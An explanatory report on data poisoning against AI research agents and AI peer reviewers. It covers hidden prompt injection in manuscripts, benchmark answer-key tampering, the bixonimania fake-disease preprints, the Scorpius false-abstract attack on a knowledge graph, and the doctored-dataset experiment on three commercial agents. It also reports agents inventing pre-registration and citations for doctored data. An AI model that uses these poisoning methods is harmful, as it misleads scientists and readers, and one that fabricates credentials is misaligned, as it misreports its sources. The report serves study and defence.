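# Poisoned benchmarks and text corpora in AI paper writing and AI peer review

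## What AI research agents and AI reviewers take from public data

Data poisoning means altering or adding to data so that a computer system that learns from it or reads it behaves as an attacker wants. The idea comes from computer security, but it now concerns science because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do two jobs that researchers used to do themselves. Some work as research agents, which search for material, run analyses and write up findings with little or no human direction. Others work as AI reviewers, which read a manuscript and produce a review, a score or a recommendation on whether to publish it. Both jobs depend on datasets, web pages, archives of old reviews, and preprints (papers posted before peer review) that strangers have put on the internet. People unknown to the scientist or the journal can change much of this material.

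### From a question to a manuscript

Suppose a transport researcher wants to know whether self-driving cars in California have fewer accidents than cars with human drivers. The researcher describes the question to an AI agent in a sentence or two without naming a dataset, and the agent chooses the data and does the rest of the work. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave three commercial agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) five topics, one of which was close to this question.

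An AI research agent begins by searching the literature. It sends queries to a search engine or an index of papers and opens the results, which may be journal articles, preprints, company reports or news pages. Editors and referees have at least looked at the journal articles, while web pages contain whatever the site's operator decides to publish. Preprints fall somewhere in between. The largest preprint server, arXiv, relies on volunteer moderators who are short of time. The Insider (2026) reported that arXiv received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and that since 1 October it has accepted no more than two a month from each submitter. The limit slows down anyone who floods the server but does little to stop a single well-made misleading paper.

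Next the agent needs accident counts for self-driving and ordinary cars in California. The two kinds of car fall under different reporting rules, so somebody has to reconcile the counts. The agent looks on platforms where scientists publish data, such as GitHub, Hugging Face, Kaggle and the Open Science Framework. Scientists trust these platforms even though, as Gyevnár and colleagues note, moderation is loose. Anyone with an account can download somebody else's dataset, change some rows and upload the result under a new description. At this point the agent judges a dataset mostly by its title, its place in the search results and its README, a file in which the uploader describes the data. A table that already merged the two reporting systems would look convenient, because the agent would not have to reconcile the counts itself.

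For a machine learning question, the agent often also needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods or models. Much of the work on automating research from end to end has been in machine learning. An agent doing this research changes a method, checks the score, keeps the change if the score rose, and repeats. The benchmark's maintainers can alter it, and so can outsiders if the maintainers accept contributed tasks. Anyone can also host a copy, which an agent may mistake for the original.

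The analysis runs on the researcher's side, but it may use outside code, because a dataset can come with loading code supplied by its uploader. The agent then writes a manuscript, which becomes public material too. Another agent with a related question may find the paper on a preprint server. Gyevnár and colleagues worry that one apparently independent finding could make a doctored dataset more credible to every agent that comes across it later.

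How closely people check the work of AI research agents varies. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes an agent whose human users checked and edited its output before submitting a paper to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a talk. The users took responsibility for the methods and claims. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) covers an October 2025 conference for papers with AI systems as first authors. It found that people contributed more to forming hypotheses and designing experiments than to analysing data and writing. People were therefore less involved in the stages where they would be most likely to notice an odd column in a table.

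### From the manuscript to a score

The paper on car accidents now goes to a conference that uses an AI reviewer. The reviewer's language model learned from a corpus, a large collection of texts, much of it public material from the web. Developers who want a specialised reviewer can train the model further on old papers and their reviews. One convenient source is OpenReview, the website where the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its submissions, reviews and discussions. Anyone the conference accepts as a reviewer adds text to that archive, and authors add their papers and replies.

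Old reviews can also influence AI reviewers without any model being retrained. The organisers of Agents4Science took anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, together with their scores and decisions, and rewrote the instructions to their AI reviewers until the AI scores agreed better with the human ones.

Human referees are a weak standard even when nobody has tampered with their reviews. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, point out that review archives record what particular referees judged at the time, with uneven effort and sometimes with interests of their own. Nobody could verify a paper's novelty or future importance on the day of the decision, so the archive has no correct answers on those points for a model to learn. The same scores are often used to test AI reviewers. A talk at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning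 conference, listed several studies that rate an AI reviewer by how well it predicts past human scores. If the training and test data come from the same archive, a fault in that archive can affect both.

To judge whether the car-accident paper is new, the reviewer has to know what others have published. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys existing systems and lists several that consult a literature corpus, including tools that match papers with referees and tools that write critiques. This step is called retrieval, which means fetching documents or data during the task. It ties a comment to a source and reduces invention, but the reviewer then has the same gaps as the collection. If the search extends to the open web, the people who could mislead the research agent can also change the reviewer's search results.

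The best-documented AI review system in actual use is the one that the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, built for their pilot. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system converts the PDF to text and keeps both versions. It then examines the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. In two of these it can run Python code to test a calculation, but only the significance stage can search the web. The system then drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and revises it. The organisers instructed it to cite only published work at relevant venues. To the extent that the model follows this instruction, an attacker cannot use the easiest route, a web page or an unreviewed preprint, and has to get something published, which takes longer.

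The remaining input is the manuscript. Its authors control all of its text, including any hidden instruction (also called prompt injection), which is text that people do not see but a language model reads and may obey.

How much an attacker gains depends on how the conference uses the AI reviews. The AAAI-26 system gave no score or recommendation, and each paper also had at least two human reviews. Of the committee members who answered a survey, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Agents4Science gave its AI reviewers far more power. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every paper from 1 to 6, and only papers with an average of at least 4.0 went on to a human expert. Of 253 papers, 79 passed and the other 174 were rejected on the models' scores alone. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, while Gemini gave 4.23. An attacker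 who raises only one model's score by three points raises the paper's average by one point.

### Training data, retrieved material and benchmarks

An attacker can therefore target the training data, the material a system retrieves during its task, or the benchmark used to judge which result is better. The choice affects the attack's timing and reach, and what a defender can do afterwards.

An attacker who poisons training data must act before a developer collects the corpus, perhaps long before, and usually cannot know whether the poisoned texts will be included. If the attack succeeds, its effect is built into the model and reaches everyone who uses it, and deleting the texts from the web later does not remove it. The effect may be a general bias in the model's judgments, or a backdoor, which is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.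 Tests that do not include the trigger will not reveal the backdoor.

Retrieved material can affect a trained model's output without changing the model itself. For this to happen, a doctored document has to be available when the agent searches, rank high enough for the agent to open it, and look credible enough to use. Once the document is removed, it no longer affects new runs, but papers that already relied on it stay in circulation.

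A poisoned benchmark can lead a research agent to choose the worse of two methods. If method A solves 80 of 100 tasks and method B solves 78, an attacker can reverse their ranking by altering the answer key for three tasks that A solves and B gets wrong, so that the key matches B's wrong answers. A's score drops to 77 and B's rises to 81. An agent that runs both methods correctly will then report that B is better and build its next experiment on B. Other groups that use the same benchmark will be misled in the same way, so their agreement is not evidence that the ranking is right.

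Researchers use the word "poisoning" differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues follow a scheme from computer security in which poisoning means corrupting a model's training, while manipulating what a trained model reads is called "evasion". Gyevnár and colleagues use the term more broadly. Their "indirect data poisoning" means publishing a doctored dataset openly so that research agents find it and reach the conclusion the attacker wants. The wider sense is defensible, since in both cases the attacker puts something false where a machine will pick it up. The defences differ, however, because a developer can filter a corpus before training, while a research agent has to check provenance (the record of where data came from, who made it and how it has changed) as it works.

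### What attackers want and what they can touch

The most ambitious attackers want the literature to support a conclusion they have chosen. Gyevnár and colleagues' historical model is the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which resolved in the late 1960s to weaken the public's belief that cigarettes cause lung cancer. In the California example, a car maker might want self-driving cars to look safer than they are, and a competitor might want the reverse. A more modest attacker wants one favoured paper accepted or a rival's paper rejected, and does not care about the conclusions of the literature as a whole. An attacker can also try to make reviews or datasets less reliable in general, which requires little precision and is hard to tell apart from an ordinary decline in quality.

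The attacker in *Distributed Denial of Science* can only publish files on open platforms and describe them falsely. The attacker has no control over the agent, its instructions or its training data, and the original dataset remains available and unaltered. The scientist using the agent is honest and asks for no particular answer. Even so, the planted finding reached the final write-up without any warning in about half of the experimental runs. An author who wants to sway an AI reviewer starts from a better position, because the author writes the document under review and knows which conference will receive it. The author normally still has no control over the reviewer's instructions or model.

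Data poisoning differs from fraud by a paper's own authors. In the corporate cases that Gyevnár and colleagues recount, a company designed or paid for a study, professional writers drafted it, academics lent their names, and everybody concealed the company's part. Because the people involved knew about the deception, questions about funding, conflicts of interest or raw data could expose them. Someone who unknowingly used a poisoned dataset would answer the same questions truthfully and hand over the data that the analysis really used. Hiding instructions in a manuscript to manipulate an AI reviewer, by contrast, is deception by the authors. An automated scan at Agents4Science found two papers with attempts to manipulate the reviewers, and the conference accepted neither.

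Accidental errors are hard to distinguish from poisoning because the difference is intent, which can seldom be determined from a file. The Agents4Science organisers ran a program that searched the web for every reference in every submission. It found matches for all references in 111 papers, roughly 44%, and flagged at least one reference as a possible invention in each of the others. A missing match does not prove that a work does not exist, but several authors complained that their models had made references up. No one planned these errors, and review archives can decline in the same way as hurried or machine-written reviews accumulate and become training material. The damage to whoever relies on the file is much the same whether a fault is accidental or deliberate, so accidental faults can indicate what deliberate ones would do.

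### How much AI already writes and reviews

The largest official use of AI reviewers so far is the AAAI-26 pilot, which ran during the conference's review period from August to November 2025. All 22,977 papers in the full review phase of the main track received one clearly labelled AI review. The system produced the reviews in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. In a survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% thought the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings either way may be overrepresented.

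Agents4Science was much smaller. It received 315 submissions, rejected 62 as incomplete and accepted 48. Authors credited AI with more than half of the work at every stage in 56.7% of the complete submissions, and with at least 95% at every stage in 23.3%. Among accepted papers, the share at the 95% level was lower, at 14.9%. The conference shows that a few hundred teams could already produce papers this way, but because it required AI authors, it cannot show how common they are elsewhere.

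Unofficial use is harder to count. The most cited figure comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026, or 21% of nearly 76,000, were fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. Pangram had run the public reviews through a model that sorts text into five grades: fully human, three degrees of AI editing, and fully AI-generated. As a check, the company ran the same model on ICLR reviews from 2022, and it labeled no human-written review as fully AI-generated.

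The check tests well for false alarms on purely human text, but it does not measure how well the model separates reviews that AI wrote from those that a person drafted and AI then heavily rewrote. The 21% depends on that distinction. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result. Because detectors can produce false positives, ICLR used them only to pick out cases for its senior reviewers, and it acted only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. Emi gives lower figures for AI text in the submitted papers than in the reviews; 61% of the papers were mostly human-written, and 9% had more than half AI text.

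A survey at ICML 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning, provides similar evidence by a different method. The organisers assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway. The survey received 1,486 responses across both policies, from a conference with over 17,000 reviewers. The organisers also hid text in the papers that made a language model put telltale phrases into its review. According to Semafor's *ai conference rejects papers over ai use*, this caught about 2% of authors, who had to review for the conference in exchange for submitting. This method only catches people who give the whole file to a model and leave the phrases in, so the gap between 2% and 22.5% is not surprising.

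Older and broader estimates vary even more. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of reviewers said they use AI to any extent in reviewing, and a text analysis that found signs of AI use in 6.5% to 16.9% of review text.

AI also influences papers before they reach reviewers. In *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (September 2026) announced that ICLR was offering authors free feedback from the tool for its 2027 conference. Only the authors receive the feedback, and it plays no part in the review. In an earlier ICML trial, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the tool's comments had led them to run new experiments.

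## Fake papers about an invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, and a small team invented an eye disease called bixonimania and began publishing material about it online. Its supposed symptoms, caused by blue light from screens, are pink eyelids and darkened skin around the eyes. She had been teaching students where language models get their training data, and she wanted an example she could follow from the first web page to a chatbot's answer. Chris Stokel-Walker reported the outcome in *Nature* on 7 April 2026. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on that article and on a podcast interview with her.

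### Two blog posts and two preprints

The name "bixonimania" first appeared on 16 March 2024 in a post on the blogging site Medium, and a second post followed. On 26 April the team put a paper about detecting the disease with machine learning on Preprints.org, a free preprint server. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared there on 6 May and describes a randomised trial that never took place.

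The team meant any attentive reader to notice that the papers were fake. The disease's name ends in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric conditions, never for eye diseases. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The May paper's funders include the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, and the word "made-up" appears three times in its descriptions of the participants. According to *Nature*, at least one of the papers also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

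Other faults take some knowledge to spot. Dermatologists sort skin into Fitzpatrick types I to VI, but the trial has results for types Q and Z. Its "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are green to red. In the abstract, fifty participants are divided between two groups, but in a table each group has fifty.

The abstract contains the impossible skin types and the wrong wavelengths, but the funders and the "made-up" participants appear only in the full text. Search tools often return only an abstract or a short extract, so a person or a program could use the paper without seeing its clearest warnings.

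To a reader who does not look up the entries, the reference list also suggests that several other groups had already studied the disease. Three of the nine entries have bixonimania in their titles, are dated 2023 or 2024, and name dermatology journals. They cannot be real studies of the disease, because the team had only just invented the word.

### What the chatbots answered

In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the questions named bixonimania, while others were only about excess colour on the eyelids due to blue light.

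These answers differ in how much they prove. Copilot's sentence contains nothing specific to the planted texts, and a chatbot could write the same about any invented name it treated as real. Gemini's answer is better evidence because nobody could guess from the name that blue light was the cause. An answer to a question that described symptoms without naming the disease is better still, since the chatbot had to supply the name itself. But that question included the words "due to blue light", which would have led a search towards the team's own pages.

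To help separate these explanations, the team could have included a control by asking the chatbots about a second invented disease on which it had published nothing. If the chatbots had described that disease just as confidently, their tendency to accept a question's premise would explain part of the result, and the planted papers would explain only the rest. Without that comparison, and with answers that varied by model and month, the experiment shows that the false claim could reach users but gives no attack success rate.

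A newsletter commentary from AI Central, also titled *Bixonimania*, describes a viral thread from May 2026 which claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with the disease. The figure was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT any health question each day.

### Training or live search

The planted text could have reached the chatbots through their training data or through a web search made when a user asked a question. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data work, and she said in the podcast that she was surprised by how much weight the preprints had received in "the database".

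The chatbots that answered questions about bixonimania in April 2024 probably found the word through live search. Developers normally stop collecting training text months before they release a model, and the word had been online for only a few weeks. The chatbots in use that month had almost certainly finished most of their training before the first blog post appeared. The April preprint was online only for the last five days of the month, and the May preprint did not exist yet. If the team asked its questions before the April preprint appeared, the chatbots could have found only the posts on Medium. In that case, the first answers show that a chatbot needs only blog posts to describe a disease, and they are not evidence that it gave special trust to scientific papers.

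Later answers are harder to trace to either training data or web search. Smithsonian magazine writes that in 2025 a user who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids to ChatGPT might still have heard about bixonimania. By then developers had had time to train new models on text from 2024, but chatbots were also searching the web more often. A user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell which source it came from.

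An experimenter could test what a model learned about the disease in training by asking it with its search function switched off. A further check would be to compare a model whose training text ends before March 2024 with a later one from the same developer, because the older model cannot have learned the disease's name. Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after Nature's article appeared, which fits live search, since a new article can enter search results within hours. But those models may still have learned the false version in training, because a chatbot that finds an article about the hoax can give the right answer even if its training text contained the fake papers.

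### A citation in a medical journal

The disease also entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes, at a hospital in the Indian state of Haryana. Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature, published the study on 27 November 2024. Patients with more severe darkening reported more screen time. In discussing the effect of screens, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure", citing the May preprint.

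They added that research on the mechanism was under way, which slightly overstated the preprint, since it had only called for such research. The patients' measurements do not depend on this sentence, which only supported an explanation the authors already favoured. Readers have less reason to check such a citation than one the main result depends on.

Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers who cite such papers let AI tools collect their references and never open the papers. That is plausible here, but nobody has shown how this reference got into the manuscript. An author who skimmed the abstract could have written the same sentence.

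Software that looks for invented references, like the program the Agents4Science organisers ran, would probably have passed the citation, because the preprint existed under that title and at that address. The program checks whether a work exists, not whether its content is true. It would have had more to flag in the preprint's own reference list.

Cureus retracted the study on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publication. According to *Bixonimania*, the AI Central commentary, the journal acted after Nature contacted it. Until then, the journal article was more useful to an attacker than the preprint, because an AI reviewer that may cite only published work, as the AAAI-26 organisers instructed theirs, should ignore a preprint but could accept a journal article that repeats its claim. A research agent working from a collection downloaded before the retraction would still find the sentence,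 with no warning.

### One false abstract in a knowledge graph

The bixonimania team could only observe the effects of fake papers, but a controlled experiment can measure them. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied an attack on a biomedical knowledge graph, a network that software builds from medical papers. Its points stand for things such as drugs, genes and diseases, and its links stand for relations that the papers report between them. Researchers use such graphs to check discoveries and look for new hypotheses, such as an existing drug that might treat another disease.

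A program reads each abstract and turns its statements into links. If an abstract reports that a drug blocks a certain protein, the program links the drug to the protein. If earlier papers tie that protein to a disease, the drug is now two links away from the disease. A second program uses the pattern of links to rank all the drugs by how relevant they seem to the disease. The new link raises the drug's rank even though nobody has given the drug to a patient with the disease. Neither program checks whether the experiment in the abstract took place.

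Yang and colleagues built a text generator called Scorpius to exploit this. Given a drug to promote and a target disease, Scorpius writes an abstract for a paper that does not exist. The team added the abstract to a collection of millions of real papers and compared the drug's rank before and after, which is the control that the bixonimania experiment lacked. For most of the drug–disease pairs tested, a single false abstract moved the drug from well down the ranking to near the top.

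The false abstract can have such a large effect because very few of the real papers mention any particular drug together with any particular disease, and researchers seldom publish a paper to report that the two are unrelated. For a typical pair, even a large collection therefore offers little protection, because it contains almost nothing to contradict the false abstract.

A defender could try to filter out unnatural-sounding abstracts by measuring perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. Odd or clumsy wording usually scores high. Scorpius's abstracts had lower perplexity than abstracts from ChatGPT, so such a filter would catch few of them. A pharmacologist who read one might still reject its content immediately, but people build these graphs by machine because nobody can read millions of papers.

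The experiment ends with the ranking. A scientist who saw the drug near the top would presumably check the evidence before starting a trial and find one paper with no follow-up, but a research agent that bases its next analysis on the ranking might skip that check.

### Unopposed and contested claims

Before March 2024, no web page used the word "bixonimania" for a disease, so every page that a search could find came from the team, and no dermatologist had written that the disease does not exist. Models had also learned nothing in training that could contradict those pages. In this situation, an attacker does not need a high search ranking, because there are no competing pages.

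Suppose the attacker instead wants chatbots to answer that smoking does not cause lung cancer. The attacker would have to get a page found and then get the model to use it over other sources. Four new web pages would compete with thousands of studies, government reports and encyclopaedia entries, most of which a search engine would probably rank higher. Even if one of the four reached the model, it would arrive alongside sources that contradict it, and the model would have been trained on many texts that give the correct answer.

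Several questions in science lie between these extremes. Pink, itchy eyelids have many well-known causes, so a chatbot given only these symptoms can draw on plenty of genuine material. But a narrow question in a young field may have only three relevant papers, and a fourth would change the balance of evidence. Scientists are also most likely to want a research agent for such questions, since a settled question needs no new study.

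Attackers can also get around true information that contradicts their false claims. *KEPo* (2026) tested poisoned text against GraphRAG, a retrieval method that turns a collection of documents into a knowledge graph and fetches passages from groups of related points. The poisoned text presents the true fact as outdated and the false one as its replacement. The system still retrieves the right part of the graph, and the language model then bases its answer on what looks like the newer information. Very short poisoned texts worked less well because they had no room for both the true fact and the false one.

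In one set of tests on three text collections, the attack succeeded in about 57% to 76% of cases when the system looked up particular items in the graph, and in about 42% to 58% when it drew on summaries of the whole graph. The attack often failed, but the presence of true information was not enough to stop it. The method is also well suited to science, because new findings do replace old ones and a model that always relied on the older source would also make errors.

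A false claim's style matters, as does the amount of text that contradicts it. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health in which Omar and colleagues sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 language models. The material included hospital discharge notes and health myths from social media. The models' safety filters could not reliably tell true claims from invented ones written in familiar clinical language. Many health myths have published refutations, so a model may accept a claim that its training data contradict. However, the researchers put the claims directly into the prompts, whereas a real attacker would need a model to find them.

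The claim that bixonimania is a real disease was originally unopposed, but online sources now contradict it. A Wikipedia article describes the disease as an invention, and news reports about the hoax are easier to find than the original posts. As one would expect with these sources available, chatbots gave corrected answers after Nature's article. But the corrections came about two years after the first false answers, and only because the people who had planted the claim explained what they had done, which an attacker who wanted the claim to last would not do.

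### Leaving the preprints online

Both preprints stayed online until after Nature's article. In a short post on 9 April, *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, Reuther (2026) asked whether the team should leave them up. The next day Preprints.org withdrew Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper had been public for 23 months. The server has since taken down the other preprint.

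The experiment needed unlabelled papers, at least for a time, because a banner announcing the hoax would have given every chatbot the correct answer. The team chose a mild complaint and filled the papers with warnings, which Osmanovic Thunström expected to keep the preprints out of training data altogether, according to the AI Central commentary. These precautions limit the harm but don't remove it. Someone with sore eyes may have an infection or an allergy that a doctor could treat, and a chatbot that blames bixonimania may delay the visit. The researchers in Haryana, partly through their own carelessness, lost a publication that included measurements from 250 patients, and they had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

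The argument for ending the experiment early is stronger than the argument against starting it. The team had its first chatbot answers by the end of April 2024, seven months before the Cureus paper appeared. Leaving the preprints up let the team see the claim enter a journal. That was the most informative part of the episode for anyone who studies the literature, but it also did the most damage to other people's work. Withdrawing the preprints cannot fully undo that damage, because the May preprint's licence lets anyone copy and redistribute it, and the withdrawal notice does not affect copies elsewhere.

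Yang and colleagues avoided most of this by poisoning a knowledge graph they controlled, so the false abstracts could not mislead anyone outside the study. A closed test like this cannot show whether preprint server moderators, journal referees or commercial chatbots would let the text through.

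## A doctored dataset that changes what research agents conclude

In a July 2026 preprint on indirect data poisoning, Gyevnár and colleagues tested false material on three commercial agents that searched real data platforms. The knowledge-graph experiment involved no commercial AI product, though both experiments kept their false material off the public internet. Gyevnár and colleagues falsified numbers instead of papers. A fake paper, like the ones about bixonimania, states its claim in words, and a reader can refuse to believe it. With a doctored dataset, the agent works out the false claim itself, perhaps with faultless code, so the claim looks like the agent's own finding.

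### The attacker and the honest scientist

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker can interfere only by uploading doctored files. The attacker can read the same papers and search the same platforms as the scientist, but does not know what the scientist will ask the agent. To preserve that limit in the experiment, one team member doctored the data and another separately wrote the research questions from a description of each topic.

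In the threat model, the attack is complete when the scientist publishes the false finding. The experiment stops one step earlier, at the agent's write-up. No human scientists read the results, so nobody knows how many would have noticed a problem before submitting a paper.

The team altered its data in four ways. It created new datasets to accompany genuine ones, inserted false records, changed existing values to alter the relation between two columns, and wrote misleading metadata (a README file or the code that loads the data). Every doctored dataset had misleading metadata. The one about self-driving cars combined all four methods, partly because the genuine figures for the two kinds of car are hard to compare. None of this takes much expertise, since a language model can help with most of it.

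### Five topics and ten false versions

The team prepared two false versions for each of five topics and put only one of the two online at a time.

| Topic | Platform | Records | What the genuine data suggest | The two false versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | Kaggle | 594 | The gap in callbacks between majority and minority applicants has changed little in recent years | The gap has grown since 2021, or has shrunk |
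| Immigration and fertility in the EU and the UK | GitHub | 931 | The two are not strongly correlated | Rising immigration drives fertility down, or falling immigration does |
| Generative AI and motivation | Open Science Framework | 3,562 | People are less motivated in a later task without the AI tool | Using AI raises later motivation, or lowers it even more |
| Traffic stops in Philadelphia | Open Science Framework | 4,310,165 | The stop rate for Black drivers has stayed about the same | The rate has fallen since 2018, or has risen |
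| Self-driving cars in California | Hugging Face | 33,862 | On raw accident counts, self-driving cars look safer | They are less safe than human drivers, or safer still |

Gyevnár and colleagues call the two goals "reject" and "exaggerate". The names suit the topics of motivation and self-driving cars. In the other three topics, the genuine data show no clear trend, so there is no effect to exaggerate. The two versions push in opposite directions instead.

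Claude Code ran on the model Opus 4.7, Codex on GPT-5.5 and Gemini CLI on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each run used one of three prompts. The minimal prompt was a single neutral sentence, the targeted prompt added some instructions on method, and the critical prompt asked the agent to weigh competing explanations and possible sources of bias. No prompt mentioned a dataset. The three agents, five topics, two goals and three prompts made 90 combinations, and the team ran each one five times, for a total of 450 runs. Each run took place in a fresh, isolated environment with internet access.

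To avoid spreading false data, the team stored the doctored files in private repositories, which only the account holder can see. It then wrote a search tool that queried the four platforms with the team's credentials, so each search covered both public datasets and the private ones. The tool also changed the field that marks a repository as private. The team read the run logs to confirm that no agent had noticed the switch.

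### Results of the 450 runs

The agents downloaded the doctored dataset in 379 of 450 runs (84.22%). In 223 runs (49.56% of the 450), false results reached the write-up without a caveat and without the agent noticing anything wrong, which the team calls full success. In another 44 runs, the false results came with a caveat or some sign that the agent had noticed a fault, which counts as partial success. A run can count as a full success even if its final conclusion does not depend on the false statistics in the write-up.

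Of the 379 runs in which the agent had the file, 223 (about 59%) ended in full success. This rate is more useful than the overall rate for estimating what would happen elsewhere, because the chance that an agent finds a file depends heavily on how it searches. If one agent in ten found a doctored dataset on the open web, and those agents behaved like the ones in the experiment, about 6% of all runs would end in full success. Research on a popular topic could still regularly produce false findings at that rate.

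The agents flagged a problem in 27 of 450 runs (6.0%). In 23 of these they blamed poor methods or a reporting error, and in only four did they recognise that somebody had manipulated the data. With the fertility data, for example, some agents pointed out that the README's strong causal claims had no basis, but they then focused on the difference between correlation and causation and did not ask why anyone had made such claims. They did not question the correlation itself, which was also false.

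The direction of the lie made little difference. The attack fully or partially succeeded in 60.44% of runs with the "reject" version and 58.22% with the "exaggerate" version. These similar rates also make up for the lack of runs without doctored data. If the agents had merely been giving the answer they would have given without the doctored data, they could hardly have accepted two opposite answers about equally often.

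The attack fully succeeded in 62.0% of Gemini's runs, 55.3% of Claude's and 31.3% of Codex's. Codex flagged the data most often, in 17 of its 150 runs, compared with seven for Claude and three for Gemini.

Full success ranged by topic from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for generative AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the prompts about self-driving cars and fertility made the agents more sceptical by drawing attention to incompatible reporting rules or disputed causes. They add that research on AI and motivation is young and its findings conflict, so the models probably had no firm expectation for the false data to contradict. This fits the bixonimania case, where no established knowledge contradicted the false claim.

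The explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it. The sceptical wording appears in the longer prompts and not in the minimal ones. Each topic also had its own platform, except for the two on the Open Science Framework, so differences between topics could partly reflect differences between search engines. The team tried to rule this out by adjusting for how many of the datasets retrieved in each run were genuine. The effect of topic remained, but the adjustment does not account for other differences between platforms, such as how they rank results.

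### Why critical prompts did not improve detection

Asking for a critical analysis reduced the share of runs that ended in a false conclusion from 61.33% with the minimal prompt to 26.67%, but it did not clearly make the agents more likely to flag the data. They did so in 3.33% of runs with the minimal prompt, 8.67% with the targeted prompt and 6.0% with the critical prompt, and differences that small could be chance.

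The agents given the critical prompt downloaded the doctored dataset less often (76.67%, down from 90.67%) because of how they searched. Some searched for a single broad word and got so many results that they missed the dataset. Others combined so many keywords that it didn't appear in the results.

Gyevnár and colleagues conclude that a prompt changes which data an agent retrieves, not what it recognises as poisoned. Their figures support the point about recognition, but retrieval explains only part of the fall in false conclusions. With the minimal prompt, 136 of 150 runs retrieved the file and 92 reached a false conclusion. With the critical prompt, 115 runs retrieved it and 40 reached a false conclusion. At the minimal prompt's rate of about two false conclusions for every three downloads, the drop of 21 downloads would account for about 14 of the 52 fewer false conclusions. In most of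 the remaining cases, the agent had the file but did not base its conclusion on it.

Judging by the logs, agents sometimes left the dataset out because it had not been peer-reviewed, but more often because they considered it too small or unsuited to the kind of causal analysis the prompt had asked for. Those are reasonable objections, but they would apply equally to an honest dataset, and an attacker could publish a larger dataset or one with a more suitable design.

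The critical prompts also covered somewhat different questions. The one about hiring was about how researchers define fairness and how automated hiring compares with human hiring. A table of callback rates does not help much with either question, so an agent could ignore the doctored file simply because it was not very useful. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a critical tone from the effect of a changed question.

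### How agents came to doubt the genuine dataset

An agent could download both the original and the doctored dataset and compare them, but this sometimes made matters worse. The README for the doctored motivation data criticised the original study's methods and described improvements that nobody had made. Some agents repeated the criticism in their write-ups and accepted the false data as the better source. The attack on GraphRAG similarly presented a true fact as outdated.

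An agent that relies on the two descriptions has only the attacker's account of how the datasets differ. It would learn more by comparing the files. If the attacker has changed existing values, the same participant or country would have different figures in the two versions, and the agent could ask for an explanation. Comparing the files helps less if the attacker has added records for years that the original does not cover, because the original has no matching records to check them against.

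Agents also gave the doctored data credentials that the README had not mentioned. One wrote that the study behind a dataset was pre-registered, meaning that the researchers had publicly recorded their plans before collecting data. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper cited the doctored dataset, when the paper cited only the original. Agents often explained surprising results by combining real publications with claims from the README, and a reader would find it hard to tell which parts came from which source. Gyevnár and colleagues describe these cases from the logs but do not count them, so it is unclear how common they were.

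### How far the success rate carries

The rate of full success has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 54%. This interval covers chance variation between runs and treats the 450 runs as independent, but those runs used only ten doctored datasets, all made by the same person. The rate could lie well outside the interval with other topics or a less skilful forger, as the spread from 36% to 69% between topics suggests. The percentages also come from particular versions of three products and may differ for later ones.

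All five topics concern society and technology, and people disagree about most of them. In chemistry or medicine, a model may have stronger priors about what is true, and a forger would need more knowledge to make data that fits them, but the scientist's readers would also need that knowledge to spot the forgery. Every dataset was a table, so the experiment does not show whether an attacker could steer an agent's conclusions with doctored collections of images or text, which much current research uses to train models.

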